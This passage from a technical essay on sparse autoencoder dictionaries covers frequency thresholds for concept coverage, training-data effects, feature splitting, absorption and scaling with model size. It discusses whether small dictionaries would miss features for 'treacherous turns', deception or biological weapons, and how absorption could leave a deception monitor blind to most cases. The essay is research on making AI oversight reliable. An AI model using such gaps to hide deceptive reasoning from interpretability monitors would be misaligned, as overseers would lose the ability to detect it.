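The explanation is incomplete, because Zipf's law accounts for how the threshold changes with dictionary size but not for its value. A threshold near $1/A$ requires $f_1$ to be near 1, so the most common concept would have to be present on almost every token, which the experiment does not test. The simplest case is also unrealistic, because a common concept may keep benefiting from extra features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens and that another feature would remove 1 per cent of the error the concept caused when it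 had no features. That feature would reduce the average error ten times as much as a first feature for an equally important concept that occurs once in a million tokens, so the autoencoder would do better to refine the common concept and leave the rare one uncovered. The 2025 paper also assumes that each feature serves a single concept and that different concepts lie at right angles, and it states that real autoencoders violate both assumptions.

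Gao and colleagues found that the typical GPT-4 feature fires less often in a larger dictionary when the number of active features per token stays the same. This gives the rule little support, because the drop is largely a matter of arithmetic. If $k$ features fire on each token, the average feature in a dictionary of $F$ must fire on a share $k/F$ of tokens, whatever the features stand for.

Coverage also depends on the amount of training text, so two dictionaries of the same size may differ in coverage if one trained for longer. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the text it needs grows in proportion to the number of features. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, by which a dictionary ten times larger gets only about four times as much text. A concept at the larger dictionary's threshold is ten times rarer,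 so it appears only about 40% as many times during training as one at the smaller dictionary's threshold. The two claims are compatible because rare concepts contribute very little to the average error, which could level off before the autoencoder has learned them.

### Checking the rule elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to repeat the threshold measurement on another language model. Artificial data would allow a cleaner test, because the researcher would know every concept and its exact frequency. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for autoencoders, provides 16,384 artificial features with set firing probabilities, packed into 768 dimensions. It matches each autoencoder unit to the artificial feature that fits it best and scores how well the two fire together. Someone could train dictionaries of several sizes on this data and check whether their coverage curves coincide,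 as Anthropic's did.

Results with such data give a reason for caution about the number of alive features. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares training methods, partly on this benchmark with dictionaries as large as the true set of features. One method averaged 0.33 dead features and scored 0.95 out of 1 on the rarest quarter of the true features. Another had only two dead features but recovered the true ones less accurately. An alive feature need not correspond to any one concept, so the rule may need a different constant for each training method. These experiments don't locate the threshold, because a dictionary as large as the true set has room for every true feature.

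### What a missing feature means in a small dictionary

Under this rule, a dictionary of 16,384 features has a threshold of about one occurrence in 16,000 tokens, or 12,000 English words. Few concepts of interest to safety researchers are likely to be that common in web text. The "treacherous turns" feature came from Anthropic's largest dictionary. If that concept occurred once in a million tokens, it would be about 60 times rarer than the small dictionary's threshold. In that case, an analyst who used such a dictionary on a small model should expect to find no feature for treacherous turns, whether or not the model represented the concept.

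This calculation extrapolates the rule far beyond Anthropic's experiment. The smallest dictionary there had about 63 times as many alive features as a dictionary of 16,384, and the subject model was presumably much larger than the models people usually study with dictionaries of that size. The threshold could well be different, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60 to change the conclusion for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens.

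A dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet could represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be represented by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. A small dictionary might likewise represent a treacherous turn through separate features for betrayal and patience. A search for a single treacherous-turn feature would miss this, but a classifier trained on all the feature activations might detect it.

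The rule is more useful for predicting which concepts will be missing from a dictionary than which will appear, because no dictionary can show a concept that the subject model does not represent, however often the concept occurs in the text. If a concept occurs far more often than the threshold and still has no feature, that is some evidence that the model does not represent it. The evidence is stronger if another model's dictionary has the feature under the same conditions.

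### Abstract concepts have no word to count

The rule was based entirely on things with names. The passages Templeton and colleagues print for the treacherous turns feature describe a company that changes its behaviour after a takeover is complete, a platform that introduces advertisements once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who need not keep a promise after a confession. None of them contains the word "treacherous". A search for the phrase "treacherous turn" would find only a tiny fraction of the text on which the feature fires, and so would make the concept seem to need a far larger dictionary than it does.

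An abstract concept may be more common than any of its instances. "Deception" covers swindles, disguises, excuses and bluffs, so it could be common enough to get a feature in a dictionary too small to have one for any of these. This would explain why Anthropic's smallest dictionary already had features for internal conflict and sycophantic praise. But nobody has measured how common these concepts are, and without a measurement the explanation fits any result, since the only evidence that a concept is common enough is that its feature appeared.

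A proper test would estimate a concept's frequency before looking for its feature, perhaps by having a language model read random passages and mark those that contain the concept. Finding ten examples of a concept that occurs once per million tokens would require reading about 10 million tokens. The marking would also have to be very accurate, because at a rate of one false positive per 100,000 tokens, false positives would outnumber true cases ten to one.

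The procedure for finding features would also need to change, because it considers only the five that fire most strongly on a concept's name. In a separate experiment, Templeton and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the most effect on the correct answer, Sacramento, but they ranked 97th and 70th by activation strength across the prompt. A top-five search might similarly miss an existing feature for deceit when a passage shows deceit without mentioning it.

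The rater's criterion would instead overstate coverage, because a feature for part of a concept was enough. A feature for phishing emails, for example, could count as coverage of deception. This makes little difference for a narrow concept like potassium, but it could make almost any dictionary appear to cover a broad moral concept.

### Changing the text instead of the width

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoder's training text or in the model's, because the two texts were very similar. In the discussion below *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the post's author proposed testing the effect of the autoencoder's text directly by training autoencoders on different mixtures of English and Arabic and seeing how much Arabic it takes before a feature for Arabic text appears. Nobody in the exchange knew of such an experiment,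 but several groups have since changed the autoencoder's training text while keeping the subject model the same.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that a dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had few that were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal items in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text on biological weapons to the autoencoder's training data, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts about biological weapons concerned the modification of pathogens. The subject model was the same, so its own training cannot explain the change. Anthropic presents this as an informal result and does not give the size of the new dictionary or the number of features specific to biological weapons before and after.

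A second case involves a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, a direction in activation space connected with declining harmful requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, found that autoencoders trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a small number of interpretable features. The feature most related to refusal was coarse, and it steered the model less well than the direction itself. An autoencoder trained on chat data did better at both reconstruction and steering. Someone using only the web-text dictionary could have wrongly concluded that a model this small has no clear representation of refusal.

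The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training existing autoencoders on chat data without changing their width. The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.86 to 0.98, so the share of the refusal direction's squared length not captured by the reconstruction's direction fell from about 26 per cent to 4 per cent. The original autoencoder already captured most of the direction, so training on web text does not always prevent an autoencoder from representing what a chat model has learned. A good reconstruction also doesn't require a dedicated feature, since several features may combine to produce it.

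Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) studied rare concepts in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They used a sample of about 9,000 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general web corpus, and fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 features for the model Gemma-2b on the retrieved text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same original dictionary on the whole corpus. They checked which tokens each feature makes the model more likely to produce. The specialized dictionary had features that promoted a much larger share of the tokens that are rare in physics papers, many of which were physics terms. The tokens a feature promotes are only a proxy for the concept it detects, but the result shows that coverage changed although the dictionary's size stayed the same.

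In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues compared the effects of text and width. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. They then removed the features responsible and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The table gives its lowest accuracy across these four groups.

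| Dictionary width | General text only | After fine-tuning on related text |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 4,096 | 48.6% | 78.8% |

A dictionary one-eighth as wide did slightly better with related text than the full-width dictionary did without it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to small dictionaries, because the researchers made theirs by keeping the first 4,096 features of the large one instead of training a new one. Gender is a common concept in web text, and the subject model had only 70 million parameters. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well text can compensate for width than of the threshold for rare concepts.

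Muhamed and colleagues also changed what training rewards. Ordinary training minimizes the average of the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_N$ on the $N$ examples in a batch. They replaced the average with

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

which is close to the average when $t$ is near zero and approaches the largest single loss as $t$ grows. A large $t$ therefore makes badly reconstructed examples count for more, and these often involve rare concepts. On the physics text, a larger $t$ gave rare tokens a larger share of the features' coverage, with the width and the text unchanged. In a test on a very small model, the cost was a slightly higher average error. The threshold that Anthropic found may thus partly reflect its decision to minimize average loss.

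*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), from the company Parsed, has the most extensive comparison across widths. The team trained autoencoders on two Gemma-2 models, of 2 and 9 billion parameters, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and widths from 16,384 to about a million features. These autoencoders explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general-purpose ones of the same capacity, and had features for subjects as specific as infectious mononucleosis. O'Neill and colleagues argue that a general dictionary uses its fixed capacity for frequent, generic patterns, which agrees with the frequency rule. However, explained variance doesn't show how many medical concepts have features, so the result supports the rule only indirectly.

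Together these studies indicate that a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's own training text matters, although they don't rule out a separate effect of its frequency in the model's training. If the rule holds when an analyst changes the text, making a concept a hundred times more common should help as much as using a dictionary with a hundred times as many alive features. Raising a concept's frequency from one in 5 million tokens to one in 50,000 takes very little extra text. Changing the text can also make comparisons between models misleading. If an analyst adds examples of deception to the text for a large model's autoencoder but not for a small model's, they may find more deception features in the large model for that reason alone.

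Adding more text on one subject also has a drawback. When a reader of *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked about training an autoencoder only on examples of refusal, one author guessed that such a narrow dataset would lead to more feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace one broader feature. With more features than it needs for the few concepts in the data, the autoencoder might use the extra ones for niche combinations, which would increase the number of refusal features without capturing any new concepts.

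## Telling newly found concepts from split features

A wider dictionary can gain features by representing concepts that a narrower one missed, or by splitting concepts the narrower one already had into finer ones. Only new concepts raise coverage, so anyone comparing two dictionaries for the same model has to ask how many of the extra features represent new concepts.

Anthropic described splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*, its 2023 study of a one-layer language model. One feature fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount that in a larger dictionary this feature split into three, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary characters. Similarly, small dictionaries had features for mathematical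 text in general, and larger ones had features for particular kinds of mathematics.

Both effects appeared in the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary split into two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. Features about earthquakes also appeared, with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary. Templeton and colleagues noticed these cases by inspecting a few groups of related features, so the cases don't show how common either effect is across a whole dictionary.

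### Matching directions and stitching dictionaries

Two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model describe the same activation space, so an analyst can compare their decoder directions without converting anything. For each feature $i$ in the larger dictionary, the analyst looks for the most similar direction in the smaller one:

$$s_i = \max_j \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and the $d'_j$ are the directions in the smaller dictionary. A value near 1 means the smaller dictionary already had almost the same direction. A low value suggests a new concept, but the formula doesn't set a cutoff.

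Leask and colleagues settled this with a test they call stitching:

1. Reconstruct a set of activations with the small dictionary and record the average squared error.
2. Add one feature from the large dictionary to the reconstruction, as active as its own encoder makes it.
3. Measure the error again. If it has fallen, the feature supplies something the small dictionary lacked. If it has risen, the reconstruction now contains the same information twice.

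A little algebra shows why this works. Let $r$ be the part of an activation that the small dictionary leaves unexplained, and let $c = f_i d_i$ be what the new feature contributes. The squared error changes by

$$\|r - c\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = \|c\|^2 - 2\,r \cdot c$$

This is negative only if the unexplained part's component along the feature's direction is more than half as large as the feature's contribution. An earthquake feature should pass if the small dictionary reconstructs earthquake text badly. If the first San Francisco feature already reconstructs San Francisco text well, a second one should fail.

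Leask and colleagues ran the test on dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with sizes from 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features. In GPT-2, features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to lower the error, while those above 0.7 tended to raise it. In Gemma, the threshold was 0.4. An analyst who applied GPT-2's threshold to Gemma would count many redundant features as new, and could wrongly conclude that Gemma represents more concepts.

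In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in a dictionary of 768. Adding these unmatched features to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29 when this feature fired and 2.70 when it didn't. The gap was half as wide in the larger dictionary.

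The 43 per cent is well above the background rate. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of the features in one had a match in the other, so about 6 per cent would have looked new without any increase in size. But the 768-feature dictionary was bound to miss a lot, because it has only as many features as GPT-2 Small's activations have dimensions. Their largest dictionary had less than a tenth as many features as Anthropic's smallest. The share of new concepts among the features Anthropic gained by going from 1 million to 34 million features could therefore be very different.

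Adding the features that did have a match would have duplicated what was already in the small dictionary. Leask and colleagues instead linked every pair of features whose similarity exceeded the threshold, and replaced each linked group in the small dictionary with its counterpart in the large one. This almost always reduced the number of active features per token, as splitting should, since one narrow feature can describe what used to take several.

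### Features that combine older ones

In some of the linked groups, one feature in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, which did not look like splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with an imaginary model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. Training favours the nine-feature version because it is sparser, although it contains no new colour or shape.

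Combining features can inflate the feature count faster than splitting them can. If a small dictionary had 20 features for kinds of speaker and 20 for kinds of deceit, a larger one could replace those 40 with 400 features, one for each pairing of speaker and deceit. An analyst could have obtained labels such as "a salesman exaggerating" or "an AI hiding its aims" by reading two of the older features together, even though the new features would look like finer distinctions in the model's understanding of deception.

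To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder. The meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from about four of its 2,304 components. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

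Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by asking a language model to pick a feature from five candidates, given descriptions of its components. The model was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each component's direction with the nearest one from such a dictionary, the second autoencoder performed only slightly worse. The larger dictionary's features were therefore at least partly built from the features of the smaller one.

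The decomposition is only partial, because the second autoencoder explained just 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The description "famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck may lie in the other 45 per cent. A feature that overlaps with older ones can still represent something new, so the decomposition is more useful for casting doubt on a count of new concepts than for correcting it.

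Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible features, and they advise analysts to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is reasonable advice for building a classifier, but it is hard to apply when comparing models, because the most suitable size might differ between them.

### When a general feature stops firing

Splitting can leave the original feature in place but stop it from firing on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named this effect absorption and studied it with features for the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a set of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, gives an example. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might fire on 95 per cent of the tokens that start with S but miss an arbitrary 5 per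 cent, because more specific features have taken over its role there.

The sparsity penalty can encourage a general feature to stop firing on a token that a more specific feature covers. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two directions of length one, at right angles, and the token "short" contains one unit of each. Two separate features would have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions could produce the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which would reduce the penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, which limits each token to $k$ active features, using one feature instead of two would leave room for another. In both cases, the "starts with S" feature no longer needs to fire on "short".

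Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption by comparing the autoencoder with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations:

1. They train a probe for each letter on part of the vocabulary. The probe's direction $p$ serves as the reference for how the model represents that letter.
2. They find the feature that best predicts the letter. They also accept further features as main features if each one clearly improves the prediction, so that a clean split into two useful features doesn't count as absorption.
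3. On the remaining tokens, they add up how much the main features contribute along $p$, and how much other features contribute.

If the main features contribute $M$ and the absorbing features contribute $B$, the token's absorption score is

$$\frac{B}{B + M}$$

For "short" in the example, the combined feature contributes everything, so the score is 1. If the general feature fired weakly and supplied 0.4 of the total, the score would be 0.6. Tokens get a score of zero when the main features account for all of the model's representation.

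Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders of seven designs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. In every design, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew, though only slightly in one called Matryoshka. Over the same range, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved. The interpretability score is unlikely to reveal cases where a feature should have fired but didn't, because each feature is tested on four passages where it fires and ten random ones, which would include such a case only by chance.

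This result may not extend far, for two reasons. All the autoencoders trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the widest may have been less fully trained, although many of the scores had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. First letters may also be an extreme case, because every word has one and a wide dictionary has narrow features for many words, which could take over from a first-letter feature. But Karvonen and colleagues found a similar decline on a different test, in which they removed a concept such as gender from a classifier by switching off the relevant features. In most autoencoder designs, wider dictionaries did worse at this, even when the researchers switched off more features to compensate for the larger size.

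### Nested training

The Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation once, with all its features available. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to do so several times, using only the first $m_1$ features, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Apart from the terms that control sparsity and dead features, the loss is the sum of all the errors:

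$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \|x - \hat{x}_{m_j}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. Suppose the sizes are 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 features. If it stopped firing on "short" because a later feature had taken over, the reconstruction from the first 1,000 would get worse. Training therefore discourages early features from relying on later ones. Absorption can still occur between features at the same level, which may be why the design didn't escape it entirely.

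Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct slightly less accurately for the same number of active features, but they did best on absorption and several related tests on Gemma 2 2B, as long as no more than about 200 features were active per token. A comparison between models therefore has to match the autoencoders' design as well as their size. If only one of two equally wide dictionaries had nested training, a general feature could look weaker in the other for that reason alone.

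### A deception feature in a wider dictionary

A general deception feature is prone to absorption because deception includes more specific concepts, such as phishing, bluffing and disguise. A token that activates a phishing feature would normally activate the general feature too. Suppose a small dictionary has only the general feature, and it fires on all of 1,000 deceptive passages. In a wider dictionary, features for phishing, bluffing and disguise fire on 300, 150 and 100 of those passages in place of the general feature. An analyst would count four deception features instead of one, and would still mark deception as covered on a fixed list of concepts. But the general feature would fire on only 450 passages, so a monitor that relied on it would miss more than half.

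These numbers are invented, since none of the studies discussed here measured absorption for deception or any similar concept. If absorption does affect such concepts, it would make a wider dictionary look better by feature count but worse for anyone relying on a particular feature. It might also explain why some features from Anthropic's smallest dictionary had no counterpart among those listed from its largest, though a simpler explanation is that the lists are incomplete.

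To adapt the first-letter procedure, an analyst could train a probe on passages that people have marked as deceptive or honest, then check which features contribute along the probe's direction. Comparing decoder directions would be less informative because the general feature may keep its direction while firing less and less often, and the narrower features may point partly the same way because they have taken on some of its role. Combining all these features would repair the monitor once the analyst had found them.

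A wider dictionary does not reliably provide a better single feature for a known concept. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight labelled datasets, covering subjects such as the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text. For each GPT-2 dictionary, they trained a classifier that could use only one feature. Its accuracy rose with dictionary size on some datasets but not on others.

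### Curved concepts and counts that level off

Some concepts seem to occupy a curved shape, or manifold, in activation space, rather than the single direction assumed so far. The days of the week are a standard example. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2 features arranged the days in a cycle. A dictionary can cover such a shape with many features, each firing on one small patch.

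*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* demonstrates tiling on a circle in two dimensions. Three features are enough to represent every point on the circle. But autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 features divided it into shorter and shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling a little because fewer features had to be active at once. The circle could take up dozens of features before the loss levelled off. An analyst who didn't know about the circle might well have labelled each feature as a separate concept.

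In the allocation problem described earlier, every feature spent on tiling is unavailable for a rarer concept. The paper works out when this becomes serious. Suppose the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the error on a concept with $n$ features falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, extra tiles keep paying off for a long time, and the number of concepts that a dictionary of $N$ features finds grows only as

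$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In a simulation from the same paper, only the most common concept was curved and every other concept needed just one feature. An autoencoder with 100 million features found 3 million concepts, so about 97 million features went to the curved one.

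It is unclear whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the paper's experiments, tiling stopped when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, and the loss then levelled off early. Real activations may well vary in this way, since a concept can be more or less strongly present. The paper suggests looking for features whose cosine similarity to their nearest neighbours is close to 1, as it should be for tiles on the same small shape. A cluster of near-identical flattery features would be a reason to suspect tiling before concluding that the model distinguishes many kinds of flattery.

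A different approach is to keep enlarging the dictionary and see whether the number of features levels off. The raw count is no use for this, because the analyst sets it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead calculate an effective number of features. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all the activation that the autoencoder produces over a sample, the effective number is

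$$F_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active features have an effective number of 10. If one of them splits into eleven equal parts, the raw count doubles to 20, but the effective number rises only to about 12.7. Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number correlated at 0.94 with the true value in toy models. They report that it converges as the dictionary grows if the sparsity penalty is appropriate.

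A plateau in this number would be some evidence that additional features were mostly splits. It would be weak evidence about rare concepts, though, because they account for so little of the total activation. Suppose a dictionary has an effective number of 10,000, and a wider one adds 1,000 equally active features for new concepts that together account for 0.1 per cent of the activation. The effective number would rise by only about 56. Features for treacherous turns and biological weapons could be among those 1,000, and the curve would still look almost flat.

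### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, which they call atoms. They prove that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more atoms, beginning with the most common, and they call this the recovery principle. Features for common atoms should therefore persist in every larger dictionary.

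The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of $m$ features recovers an atom of frequency $p_i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the atoms are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. The atom has to be common compared with the combined frequency of all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. This is a demanding condition. If frequencies fall as $i^{-2}$, the guaranteed number of atoms grows only as the square root of the dictionary size. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations, and they consider the theorem's guarantee weaker than it could be.

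The theorem also assumes that the autoencoder uses the right number of active features per token. If it uses too few, training will favour blends of atoms. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a family of three atoms for pet, dog and cat. If the dictionary has one feature for the family, that feature blends all three atoms and fires on every pet. If it has two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no feature fires on both animals. If it has three, it can have a feature for each atom, including a general one for pets. The two-feature stage is absorption, which on this account should be temporary.

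To test the theory, they trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one vector, which search engines and similar software use to compare texts. They counted a feature as persistent if every larger dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. No two features could share a match. In the main experiment, they increased the number of active features, $k$, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. In a second version, they retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with $k$ at 128.

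| Embedding model | Dictionary size | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k$ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries survived a 32-fold increase in dictionary size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrower ones. The lower figures at 32,768 are weaker evidence of replacement than they appear, because two training runs of the Gemini dictionary at that size shared only 54.5 per cent of their directions.

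Peng and colleagues also found a general feature that became narrower and then broadened again as the dictionary grew. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 features, one feature for words starting with "a" fired on at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups ("ab", "ah", "ap" and "as"). At 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still fired on every "ah" word but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the words in the other three groups, which now had their own features. At 131,072, it fired on at least 93 per cent of the words in each group, even though all four groups also had their own features.

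The fading disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest. They infer that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. On average across the word beginnings, places and species they tested, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features did best at every level, from the most general category to the most specific.

### How much the two accounts disagree

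Leask and colleagues ask how many features in a larger dictionary are new, while Peng and colleagues ask how many in a smaller one survive, which explains some of their disagreement. A larger dictionary could keep 70 per cent of the smaller one's features and still add many new ones, as well as many splits and combinations. Of the 131,072 features in the largest Gemini dictionary, at most one in eight would match a persistent feature from the dictionary of 32,768. Persistence doesn't show whether the rest are new concepts, splits or combinations.

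Leask and colleagues see combinations like the Einstein feature as a normal result of making dictionaries larger, whereas Peng and colleagues expect them to break up into atoms if the dictionary is large enough and has enough active features. Both views are consistent with the GPT-2 experiments. The dictionaries in those experiments grew 128-fold, but the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44, so Peng and colleagues would also expect combinations there. Karvonen and colleagues also found less absorption when more features were active. The evidence that sparsity matters is therefore stronger than the evidence that width itself is harmful.

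Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Claude 3 Sonnet. The features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio have similar directions, and they interpret these features as blends that share an atom for the region. They predict that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too strong for dictionaries of that size. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between the features for different "a" beginnings fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, as the theory predicts. But $k$ also doubled between those sizes, so this result doesn't show whether the extra width or the extra active features caused the drop.

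The evidence for the theory is weaker for value-related features than the 70 per cent figure implies. The persistent features tended to be common, and few concepts that interest safety researchers are likely to be common. Embedding models also represent whole passages so that they can be compared, while studies of deception features mostly use the token-by-token activations of models that generate text. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions.

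A feature can also keep its direction but stop firing on some inputs. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini features and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron features at 4,096 were persistent. They required a correlation of at least 0.7, which is less strict than it sounds. If a rare feature is simply on or off, and its counterpart fires on a share $q$ of the same occasions and nowhere else, the correlation between them is about $\sqrt{q}$, so the counterpart could miss half the occasions and still pass. A deception feature that no longer fired on any case of phishing or bluffing might still count as persistent.

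The right number of active features is also hard to choose, because nobody knows how many atoms a typical activation contains, and the number may differ between models. If a larger model combines more concepts on each token, a setting that suits a small model could produce more combined features in the large one, for a reason unrelated to dictionary size. Peng and colleagues cite a proposal to choose the setting that makes the features' directions most nearly perpendicular, which an analyst could apply to each model separately.

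Testing the disagreement directly would take fairly little compute. The test would retrain the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features with two, four and eight times as many active features, and run the second autoencoder on each version. If the Einstein feature still broke down into scientists, Germany and famous people, that would be strong evidence against the theory of atomic features, at least for that model.

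## What the size of the model itself changes

The experiments on rare concepts and feature splitting kept the subject model fixed and changed the dictionary or its training text. Researchers who change the model often change the dictionary as well. The comparisons that avoid this give good reason to think that a larger model needs more features to describe it. But they measure reconstruction error or responses to translated sentences, so they don't show whether the extra features would include richer ones for deception or power-seeking.

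### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 and on models of various sizes that share its architecture and training setup. They took activations from five-sixths of the way through each model, scaled them all to the same length, and always allowed 32 active features per token. The larger the model, the more features its autoencoder needed to reach a given reconstruction error.

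In the larger models, the error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. For a single model it roughly follows

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-b} + e$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $e$ is the error that would remain with any number of them. Halving the part that can still fall takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many features. To take two invented values, that is 32 times as many if $b$ is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if $b$ is 0.1. Because $b$ was smaller in the larger models, no single expansion factor would make the dictionaries for two models equally faithful at every level of error. Using the same number of features for both puts the larger model at a disadvantage.

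A larger model may well represent more concepts, using more directions in its activations, so a dictionary of a given size would miss more of them. The limit of 32 active features could also produce this result. If the larger model combines more concepts on each token, too low a limit would favour features for combinations of concepts. Representing these combinations takes a much larger dictionary, even when the number of concepts is the same.

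The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders gives an idea of how much this limit matters. With $k$ active features per token, the normalized error is

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\,\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

where $\beta_n = -0.017$ and $\gamma = -0.042$. Collecting the terms that contain $\ln n$ gives

$$b = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

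For GPT-4, $b$ is about 0.16 with 32 active features per token ($k = 32$) and 0.22 with 128, so halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many features at the lower $k$ and 23 times as many at the higher. A low $b$ can therefore mean that $k$ is too small for the model. Because $k$ is 32 for every model in the series, the experiment can't separate the effect of more concepts in total from the effect of more concepts per token.

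Larger models' error might also fall more slowly because their activations are noisier, which would be unrelated to concepts. Gao and colleagues found that their formulas fitted much better with an error term that never goes away, and they suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise. Adding features to an autoencoder barely reduces error from noise, because noise has no recurring directions. Gao and colleagues suggested noise only to explain why the error levels off, and did not use it to explain differences between models.

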